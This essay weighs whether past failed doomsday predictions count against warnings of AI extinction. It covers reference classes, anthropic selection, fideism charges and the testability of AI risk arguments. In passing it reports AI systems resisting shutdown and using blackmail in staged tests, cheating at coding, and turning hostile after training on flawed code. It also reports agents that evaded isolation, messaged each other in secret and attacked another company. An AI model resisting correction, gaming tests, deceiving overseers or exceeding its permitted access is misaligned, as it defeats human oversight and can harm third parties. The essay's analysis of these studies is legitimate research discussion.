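He posted this on 8 September, and two days later Forlini (2026) reported that it had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, reports that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation, especially the one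 from Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon and still works at Anthropic.

Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the audience. He also suspects an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

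On 11 September the American editorial page Issues & Insights replied to Coxon's warning with the argument from past failures. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed the warning above two older ones, quoting Greta Thunberg as writing in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years", and the biologist Paul Ehrlich as saying in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death during the next decade. It also cited President Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. The editors said that after so many false alarms they were not going to worry about this one.

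Ehrlich's prediction failed badly. It implied between one and two billion deaths in a world of about 3.7 billion people. Famines did kill millions in the 1970s, but the world's population grew by some 700 million. The other examples are weaker. Thunberg's five years, as quoted, are a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not for extinction. Carter said the oil would run out if demand kept growing by 5 per cent a year, and he was asking Americans to curb that growth. The editorial also shortens Coxon's sentence at the top of the page to "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", which turns a report of what researchers think possible into his own flat assertion.

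James Lewis makes the same argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, except for nuclear war, which he thinks could have ended civilisation. One of his examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts this as a failure because he puts Covid-19's death toll at 7 million in three years, but that figure includes only the deaths that governments recorded. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, so the pundit's forecast looks roughly right.

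The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, says that catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate the harm and underestimate how well people adapt. He cites the fear in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment, which is a fair example. He also cites the computer executive who saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home, and the head of Microsoft who thought the iPhone would never sell. Both men were wrong because they expected too little of a new technology, so if these examples are relevant to AI, they probably count against the sceptics.

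### What 200 failures are worth

A critic could easily find many better examples than these in the history of religion. In 1524 some 20,000 Londoners are said to have left their homes for higher ground because astrologers had forecast a flood that would end the world. The German mathematician Michael Stifel calculated that Judgment Day would begin at eight in the morning on 19 October 1533. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, named six dates between 1994 and 2011.

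The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn a record like this into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next time as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen from how often it has happened before. Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every chance from zero to certainty was equally plausible. In effect, the rule adds an imaginary success and failure to the record, so the estimate never falls to zero just because something has not happened yet. After 200 failed prophecies, it gives a chance of 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent, that the next one will come true.

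That number looks more precise than it is. The rule treats each prophecy as a separate trial, but Camping used the same method for all six of his dates. If counting each prophet only once leaves 100 trials, the estimate doubles to 1/102.

The result also depends on the imaginary success, which is far too generous to prophecies of this kind. By the same rule, the chance that the next 200 prophecies will all fail is 201/401, so there is about an even chance that at least one will come true. Nobody should believe that about Camping's successors. A critic could reasonably say that the real chance for a date calculated from scripture is thousands of times smaller than the rule implies.

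The record of failed predictions is strong evidence against the next doomsday prophet like Harold Camping. A critic who wants to use it against Coxon has to show that Coxon and Camping are similar enough for the same record to apply to both.

### Choosing the list

Forecasters call such a list of past cases a reference class, and they use it to get a starting estimate, or base rate. The choice of reference class can affect the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

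Someone who trusts scientists might prefer a list of scientists' warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes 14 hazards and gives the dates when people could first have acted on them. Reports of injuries from radiation appeared in 1896, a credible warning about asbestos in 1898, and one about the gases that damage the ozone layer in 1974. All three warnings were right. In most of the cases in this report and its sequel, governments did too little or acted too late.

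A more pessimistic person might say that superintelligence would be more like a new species than a pollutant. Dave Rollo (2026), in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, compares the danger to what people have done to other animals, noting that humans and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the mass of all mammals. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive when our species began to spread out of Africa, and all of them have died out.

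| Reference class | Record | Estimate from Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dated religious prophecies | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5 per cent |
| Hazards in the European report | 14 of 14 did harm | 94 per cent |
| Other kinds of human, after ours spread | 4 of 4 died out | 83 per cent |

The same formula can give almost any answer, depending on the list, and each list is flawed. The European report's hazards became famous because they did harm, so every one was certain to count as harmful, and none of them threatened extinction. The four kinds of human all met our ancestors, so they are closer to one case than four, and researchers still argue about how far our ancestors were to blame. A list of introduced species would give a much lower figure. By a common rule of thumb, about one in ten species that people bring to a new country establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those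 becomes a pest, which gives 1 per cent.

A list of past predictions is more useful if someone chose them before looking at how they turned out, and if they resemble the new case in whatever makes a prediction succeed or fail. Stifel went wrong because he turned letters of the Bible into numbers, and there is no reason that should predict anything. If a computer scientist who expects AI to escape human control is wrong, it will be for a different reason, such as a mistake about how systems learn. We can learn very little about how often she makes that kind of mistake by counting Stifel's failures.

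The critic can reply that scientists lose much of their advantage when they predict the end of the world. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* says that people should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old to read a scan, but might want to give the two equal weight on a coming apocalypse. This is an overstatement, because an engineer at least knows what the machines can do now. But it is partly right, because doctors get better at reading scans by finding out when they were wrong, and no one has had that kind of practice with extinction.

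The most relevant precedents are warnings by scientists that a new technology might destroy humanity, and there are few of them. Researchers on the atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and later generations worried about radioactive fallout, particle accelerators and "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have used up everything else. Another warning came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). That failure is a good reason to trust his dates less, but, as the review points out, someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

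If this list had a dozen entries, all of them failures, Laplace's rule would give 1/14, or about 7 per cent. Most of that comes from the imaginary success the rule adds, rather than from history. Forecasters often face this trade-off when they choose which cases to count, because the more closely the cases resemble the new one, the fewer there are and the less forecasters can learn from them.

### Nobody survives to record a correct prediction

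Any list of past predictions of human extinction must consist entirely of failures, however great the danger was, because if one had come true, no one would be alive today. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this point against people who find the record reassuring. The underlying idea comes from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who called it the "anthropic shadow". They argued that people underestimate how often catastrophes happen if they judge from a past that they had to survive in order to study.

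Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where extinction never happens, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where each of 200 predicted dates brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. After the last date, people survive on all the safe planets and on about 134 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all these planets find the same unbroken record of false alarms, so a historian cannot tell from the record alone which kind of planet she lives on.

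She might still take some comfort from it, because about 88 per cent of the inhabited planets are safe, compared with half of the planets at the start. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point with a coin. Someone tosses a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, will probably paint a blue tile red. A person who finds the tile still blue should estimate the coin's bias by counting heads in the usual way, without adjusting for the tile. The essay's defender replies that people can see a red tile, but nobody can observe her own extinction.

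The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that the commenter is right. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss, he should wonder whether they missed on purpose, even though he would be dead if they hadn't. Survival can therefore be evidence even when the survivor could not have observed the alternative. Philosophers haven't settled the question, but the selection effect at most makes the clean record uninformative, which is not a reason to think the danger is high.

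The selection effect also applies only to predictions that would leave no witnesses, and most failed predictions would have left many. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of people would have lived through the famines and historians would have described them. The same is true of much religious prophecy. Camping said that God would take about 3 per cent of humanity to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later, so the other 97 per cent would have been left to witness the disappearances. Nobody saw this happen, and the selection effect cannot explain why.

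Survivors can also look for near misses. If disasters that could have killed everybody had been common, we would expect to find many more that killed a tenth or a half of all people. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, but disasters on that scale have been rare, which is some evidence that total ones are rarer still. This evidence is mainly about old dangers such as plagues and volcanoes, because AI did not exist for most of the period it covers.

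### Warnings that people acted on

Some predictions of disaster fail because people believe them and act to prevent the disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFC use, and a United Nations panel said in 2023 that the layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040.

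Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, though a critic who asks only whether the disaster happened will call their warning a false alarm. Scientists measured the damage and identified the chemistry behind it. NASA researchers later simulated a world that had kept using CFCs, and in the simulation two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

The year 2000 bug is harder to judge. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900, and some people expected power cuts, bank failures and worse. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some faults were still serious for the people they affected. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. That suggests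 the worst predictions would have failed anyway, though the comparison is imperfect because an Italian bank may have used software that an American company had already repaired.

A critic's bias on this point may be unintentional. As the European Environment Agency observes, the costs of prevention are usually easy to see, while the harm from doing nothing is vague and comes later. Everyone who paid for Y2K repairs in 1999 could see what they had spent, but not any disaster the repairs prevented.

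The scoring can change the base rate a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of ten warnings two came true, six were plainly false, and people acted on the other two in time. If the critic counts the last two as false, the success rate is 20 per cent. If she counts them as true, it is 40 per cent, and if she leaves them out, it is 25 per cent. The fairest method is to treat each warning as a claim about what would have happened if nobody had acted, and then look for evidence for or against it. NASA's simulation provides such evidence, and the comparison with Italy partly does. Where there is none, she should leave the warning out.

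A claim that a warning averted disaster should count only if there is evidence to check, since otherwise any prophet could claim to have saved the world. Jonah could say that Nineveh was spared because its people heeded him, and no historian can check that, but the chemists who warned about the ozone layer could point to measurements.

Critics can also count warnings as false alarms when they were not. A common complaint is that cautious governments regulate dangers that do not exist. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples and judged that only four were clear cases. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or no government had acted on the alarm.

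### Palladium's pattern and Scott Alexander's objection

The Palladium essay, by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes the argument better than the editorial because it explains why people keep making failed predictions of doom. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear before 1914 that technology would end civilisation. Some British intellectuals in the nineteenth century worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The First World War then persuaded nearly everyone that the next war might destroy Europe. Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that European civilisation would be wiped out, chiefly by attack from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, a terrible toll but similar to that of the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. People still expected civilisation to end, from a succession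 of new causes.

He thinks each of these fears develops in much the same way:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. They are usually right about this.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which the careful ones admit.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the caveats.
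4. The public waits for twenty or thirty years, loses interest and moves on to something else, without anyone having refuted the original argument.

He thinks the weak point is the step from "possible in principle" to "soon". A critic of AI risk can therefore ask which evidence supports the predicted date and which supports only the possibility.

But some of his examples are not failed predictions. He counts the fear that a nuclear war would end civilisation among the apocalypses that never came, but no nuclear war on that scale has happened, so the prediction remains untested. He is also sceptical of "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine, though other scientists still defend it. He includes CFCs and smog among the problems that industry solved, but notes that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory, so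 those warnings seem to have worked.

He admits that the pattern cannot settle any particular case. He says that weapons and machines do become more destructive over time and that "surely we are closer today than in 1918", but this does not show whether the danger is five years away or five hundred. He advises readers to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

Scott Alexander doubts that such lists can show even as much as Landau-Taylor wants them to. In 2024 he wrote about an online thread that pointed out that people had once feared coffee, and implied that AI would turn out to be just as harmless. Alexander answered that people have also feared things that did happen, and have failed to worry about things that killed them, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He compared the thread's reasoning to hearing that a fool once denied that halibut are fish, and concluding that AI must be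 a fish too.

A single failed prediction of doom is weak evidence that fears of AI catastrophe are mistaken. It shows that confident people can be wrong, but everybody knew that already. It may bring to mind many other false alarms, but no one has counted whether false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. It might still add a little to other evidence, depending on how the writer found it. If the writer picked a past fear at random and it proved groundless, readers have learned a little, but if the writer went looking for groundless fears, they have learned only that at least one exists.

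Alexander noticed that his own side argues this way too. People who worry about AI like to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert was once wrong about what was impossible, but it is no better evidence about superintelligence than the mistaken fears about coffee are.

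Even the fear of coffee was not clearly mistaken, since some kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues that many old pessimists correctly predicted changes, such as the loss of recited poetry and of children who roam alone, and that we call them wrong because we don't mind those changes. A correct prediction of extinction could not be dismissed this way, because nobody would be left to dismiss it.

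Alexander's objection defeats the editorial, which offers a few chosen examples. It is weaker against Landau-Taylor's main claim, that people are drawn to stories about the end of the world and accept them on thin evidence. If that is true, popular alarm is a poor guide to danger. A researcher could measure how poor by collecting every warning of disaster from, for example, one newspaper in one year, without knowing how any of them turned out, and then checking them all.

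### A low starting estimate that evidence can change

The record justifies starting with a low estimate. Most predicted catastrophes don't happen, so a person who has heard nothing about AI except that somebody expects it to kill everyone should think that unlikely. Jacob Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that "things continue roughly as they were" is a sensible default for most questions. But he criticizes experts for sticking to it when they face something new without a good historical comparison, as many did in the first weeks of Covid.

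How far the estimate should rise depends on the evidence. To reach Hubinger's 10 per cent, a listener who starts at 1/202, or odds of 1 to 201, needs evidence that is about 22 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If she starts at one in ten thousand, the evidence must be about 1,100 times as likely. The choice of list therefore matters a lot to someone who knows little about AI, and less as she learns more.

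One such piece of evidence is an incident reported in The Spectator Australia. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a secret message board, exchanged some 70,000 messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is more likely if AI systems are hard to control than if they are easy to control, so it should raise her estimate. But it shouldn't raise it by a factor of 22, because someone who expects engineers to learn from their mistakes would also expect some mistakes. If she has already used the old prophecies to set her starting estimate at half a per cent, she can't use them again as a reason to ignore what happened in July.

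## Whether the argument for AI risk can be tested

Someone who starts with a low estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe can revise it only if the argument for that risk implies something she could observe. Some critics say it implies nothing observable, so people who accept it must be relying on faith. Philosophers call this fideism, or holding a belief without evidence or proof.

### Bringsjord's charge of fideism

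The most systematic version of this charge is about the singularity. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord adapt a framework from the philosophy of religion. They published an abstract in 2011 and a full chapter, with Paul Bello, in 2012. Selmer Bringsjord is a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

They start with claims that are "weighty", because a great deal would follow if they were true, and "unseen". The chapter adds that the event must be remote in time. Their model is the miracles in the Christian creeds, such as the resurrection of Jesus, and they think the prediction that machines will surpass human intelligence within a century or so has the same features. A person who believes such a claim can follow one of three rules:

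- *Rationalism.* She needs a deductive proof or argument for it.
- *Empiricism.* She needs direct perception of the being or event in question.
- *Fideism.* She ought to believe it even though she has no evidence, or has evidence against it.

Rationalism and fideism each have a strong, a moderate and a weak grade. Strong rationalism requires a proof, while moderate rationalism accepts one "evident" argument. The boldest fideists believe self-contradictory claims, and the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard praised faith in the absurd.

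The Bringsjords then look for support for the singularity under the first two rules. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued in 2010 that people will build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that this will lead to a more intelligent one, and that the process will end in superintelligence. The Bringsjords reply that his first premise isn't certain, because human minds might be able to do calculations that no ordinary computer can do, even in principle. Perception doesn't support the singularity either, because nobody has seen it. The evidence people could observe in 2011 was against it, since any sharp toddler was far better at conversation than a machine.

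"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" concludes that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who rely on faith rather than reason, whether or not the singularity happens. It even ranks them below Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz, Christians who disliked fideism.

The comparison with a toddler is now a problem for this argument. Computers can hold long conversations, and they routinely write programs from a mathematical description, a milestone the chapter had proposed. If the toddler's superiority over computers was evidence against the singularity in 2011, the loss of that superiority must be some evidence for it, so the belief was open to evidence all along.

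The standard is also very high. Nobody can perceive a future event, and few predictions about the world follow from a proof. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will probably become ill relies on statistics and some understanding of what smoke does to lungs, not on proof or perception. Unless the weaker grades include reasoning like hers, the framework classifies most forecasts as articles of faith. Vernor Vinge replied to the chapter that people who plan for future technology can rarely get decisive proofs or experiments, and have to watch for symptoms and benchmarks instead.

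Another objection, from a commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on LessWrong, is that a fideist thinks she has no evidence and doesn't need any, whereas most believers in the singularity think they need evidence and have it, so at worst they are wrong. The Bringsjords could answer that they are judging what the belief rests on, whatever the believer thinks. But by that standard, a mathematician with an undetected error in her proof would also be a fideist, and "fideist" would mean little more than "mistaken".

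### Proudfoot on immortality and Kelly on superhuman AI

Another chapter in the same volume, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, discusses what she calls "technological supernaturalism", the belief in digital resurrection that Moravec and Kurzweil share. She raises an old objection to their idea that a person is a pattern. If a machine runs two copies of a dead woman's pattern, both have an equal claim to be her. If both are her, they must be the same person as each other, even though they could lead separate lives.

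This belief can't be tested by observation. A perfect copy would answer every question as the woman would have, so no interview could establish whether she had survived or someone else had inherited her memories. But the AI risk argument doesn't depend on this belief.

Proudfoot also objects to the assumption that superhuman machines would be kind enough to resurrect us. Theologians have long warned against guessing at God's moral attitudes, and she applies their caution to posthuman minds. People who fear AI apply the same caution when they say nobody should count on a superintelligence being kind.

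Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, is closer to the AI risk argument. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of WIRED, says that the fear of a superhuman takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence, which makes it "more akin to a religious belief":

1. AI's abilities are already growing exponentially.
2. Developers will build machines whose intelligence is as general as a person's.
3. A silicon computer can think the way people do.
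4. There is no upper limit to intelligence.
5. A superintelligence that keeps improving itself could overcome most human difficulties.

Kelly thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He may be right, but the AI risk argument requires only a system that is better than people at the things that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, research and breaking into computers. It also requires only that intelligence can go well beyond ours, not that it can be infinite. Kelly asks how we know that we are not already at the maximum. Human brains have to be small enough to fit through a birth canal, so it would be a strange coincidence if their intelligence were the limit for all possible machines.

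His first objection, that he could find no measure on which AI's abilities were growing exponentially, is weaker now. Researchers have since measured the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, and it has grown roughly exponentially for several years. He also thought that only something like wet brain tissue could produce very human-like thought. Language models run on silicon and write like people, though this doesn't settle whether they think like people.

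Kelly's fifth objection is the best. It criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can cure ageing just by reading every paper about it, because cells take time to respond to treatment and somebody has to run the experiments. For the same reason, a superintelligence might need months or years of laboratory work to produce a new weapon, and people might notice. This makes a sudden attack less likely, but it protects people less if they have already put the system in charge of the laboratories.

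### Andreessen's questions and the case against Yudkowsky and Soares

In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen asked people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He said that they mostly had no answer except that nobody could prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint in detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will produce systems with alien goals, and that once such a system is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

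Barnett and colleagues say this is a claim about existing methods, so there should be evidence of it in existing systems. In the chapter on misalignment they found a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research. An online appendix lists real cases, including models that blackmailed people in staged tests, cheated at coding or flattered their users, and Grok, which praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human vices, so these cases fit a theory of human-like drives better than a theory of alien ones.

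Barnett and colleagues also ask why AI's good behaviour doesn't count as evidence against the risk. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training did not cover, and it is rarely caught planning to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained it to seem friendly, so its friendliness shows little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office is trying to poison everyone. She might be, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

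They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution, and write that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection can alter an animal's brain only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, a method that adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and that children usually learn the values of the culture around them.

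Finally, they call the method of Yudkowsky and Soares "theology", meaning that it consists of long chains of reasoning about ideal, enormously powerful beings, explained through parables and leading to a final choice between safety and extinction. They don't use the word to mean "wrong", since they wouldn't call belief in a flat earth theological.

### Replies to the charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered the general charge a year before the book came out. His *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* tells a parable about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays its early investors with money from later ones. The scheme's spokesman points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 per cent of it. He says that anyone who expects a collapse is relying on an untested theory, and that the theory can't be falsified because the sceptic won't say when the collapse will come.

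The past payments fit an honest fund and a fraud equally well, so an investor can't tell from them which one it is. Predicting the next payment from the earlier ones also requires a theory that the fund is honest. Yudkowsky adds that being easier to refute doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. A single toss can refute the theory that a coin always lands heads but not the theory that it is fair, and that is no reason to prefer the first theory.

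The parable is a good answer to people who treat friendly chatbots as proof that future AI will be safe. But it doesn't show that AI is like the fraud rather than the biscuits. We suspect unusually generous funds because we know of many frauds, and we have no comparable record of superintelligences. A fraud can also be detected before it collapses. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned American regulators about Bernard Madoff's fund years before it failed in 2008, partly because its returns were too smooth to be real.

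Researchers can try something similar with AI. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Observation can therefore sometimes reveal a hidden goal, at least when people put it there and know there is something to find.

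In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. replies to that essay point by point. S.K. says that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking us, and its restraint would be poor evidence of good intentions. S.K. also thinks that some AI behaviour is alien, such as one ChatGPT model's obsession with spirals, and that human-like drives would not be reassuring, because humans have committed genocide.

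Other defenders reply that the argument does not require AI to have alien goals. One reader who answered Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum said that even a single superintelligent human would be dangerous, because their wishes would differ from everyone else's. Another denied that developers have fine control over what a model learns. Gradient descent changes every connection, this reader said, but it does so according to a simple score that developers often choose by guesswork.

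An experiment from 2025 supports that last point. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on thousands of examples of code with security flaws, and it began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AI should enslave people. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that "you do get what you train for". But researchers at OpenAI soon found that a few hundred good examples could undo most of the damage, which fits the expectation that engineers will learn from their mistakes.

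The replies do not answer one of the critics' points. If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail and cheating as evidence for their theory, they have to count the absence of such behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are misaligned, and a test fails 12 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 28 that fail, 12 are misaligned, or about 43 per cent. Of the 72 that pass, 8 are misaligned, or about 11 per cent. A tester who began with a 20 per cent estimate that a system was misaligned should therefore raise it if the system fails and lower it if the system passes. If she thinks misaligned systems hide so well that a pass is no evidence of safety, she should say so before the test, and then explain why so many of them fail.

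### Testing the steps of a disaster nobody can observe

Critics who call the argument untestable may mean that nobody can observe the final catastrophe in advance, or that the argument makes no predictions about the steps towards it. The first complaint is true of every forecast of human extinction, and Barnett and colleagues say that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. The second complaint, if true, would be much more damaging to the argument.

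The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a possible disaster of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. The physicists could not safely settle the question by setting off a bomb.

Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast hot air would lose it as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that made a fire more likely, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as they could. Even at the most dangerous temperature, the air lost energy about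 1.6 times as fast as it gained it, so the fire would go out.

The fear of igniting the atmosphere was therefore testable, although the event itself was not, because the fear depended on particular quantities that laboratory measurements could have shown to be dangerous. Such calculations can still go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the yield.

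The comparison is of limited help to either side of the AI debate, because the physicists had well-tested equations for radiation, while nobody has an equation for predicting the goals a system will acquire from training. Without one, Yudkowsky can't calculate that a superintelligence will be hostile, and Barnett and colleagues can't calculate a margin of safety.

Yudkowsky often replies that the outcome of a process can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner playing a chess engine can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. That is true, but the beginner is sure because the engine has won thousands of games. No such record exists for a superintelligence against humanity, so people have to examine the steps separately.

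### What each step predicts

Some of the evidence on these steps comes from staged tests. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of problems and told them to allow a script to shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour, so the model may only have been trying to finish its work. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, reported that special training had cut o3's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

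| Step | What it predicts | What would count against it | What work in 2025 and 2026 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build a superintelligence | AI does longer and harder work, including AI research | Years without progress, despite more money and computing power | AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. |
| 2. It is misaligned | Training produces behaviour that developers did not want or expect | Developers correctly predict how a system will behave in new situations | Flawed code made a model hostile in general. Good examples mostly repaired it. |
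| 3. It has reason to resist correction | Systems with a goal interfere with shutdown, though nobody asked them to | Capable systems with long-term goals accept shutdown when they think it is real | Some models resisted or used blackmail in staged tests. Ambiguous instructions explain part of this. |
| 4. People cannot correct it | Deception becomes harder to detect as systems improve | Inspectors keep finding hidden goals in ever more capable systems | Three of four teams found a planted goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face. |
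| 5. The harm is total | AI becomes able to defeat people and run what it needs without them | Some necessary stage turns out to need willing human help | No direct test exists. Researchers can test only separate abilities. |
| 6. There is no second attempt | Safety methods that worked on weaker systems fail on one that can win | The same methods keep working on systems that could do great harm | Developers have corrected many faults between versions, but never in a system able to defeat everyone. |

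The first four steps lead to predictions that researchers can check now, and the results are mixed. The fifth can be tested indirectly, for example by studying how long a new weapon would take to develop. The sixth is the hardest to test, because the decisive case would be a system able to defeat us. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between such a system and one too weak to succeed. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point to Microsoft, which no one can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time in this middle range. They therefore predict that people will see AI systems cause serious but limited harm, and then see engineers prevent the next system from doing the same.

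We can also use the table to answer Andreessen's third question. We would be getting into a danger zone if systems resisted shutdown despite clear instructions, if inspectors could no longer find planted goals, or if fixes that worked on one model stopped working on the next.

### Predictions that failed or changed their meaning

In 1993 Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," as quoted in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*. He added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. No superintelligence existed by 2023, but the forecast could still be defended on the grounds that we had the means by then and had not yet put them together. The wording is so loose that it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. Vinge's prediction is easier to check where he says, in the same essay, that he would be surprised if superhuman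 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Yudkowsky has a longer record of predictions. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his prediction of a singularity by 2021 among his early errors, and says he has acknowledged changing his mind about deep learning, the method behind current AI. He had expected a small group to write a program that improved itself, and thought little of neural networks. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would get language models to behave in a friendly way. These errors weaken his account of how a superintelligence would come about more than they weaken the claim that one would be dangerous.

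Yudkowsky has also made successful predictions. In 2021 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave less than 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which is modest evidence that Yudkowsky understood the speed of progress better. Their bet was not about whether AI could be dangerous, which both men think it could be.

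Predictions are hardest to judge when defenders say that critics misunderstood them. Old stories about AI often involve a machine that takes an order too literally, like the enchanted broom that floods the sorcerer's house. Language models usually understand what people mean, so critics say the prediction failed. Defenders reply that the danger was always a machine that understands us and doesn't care. They have some evidence, since Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* in 2014 that an AI might know what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. But someone who had read only the stories could fairly have expected AI to misunderstand people, and a safe system would need to understand them, among other things.

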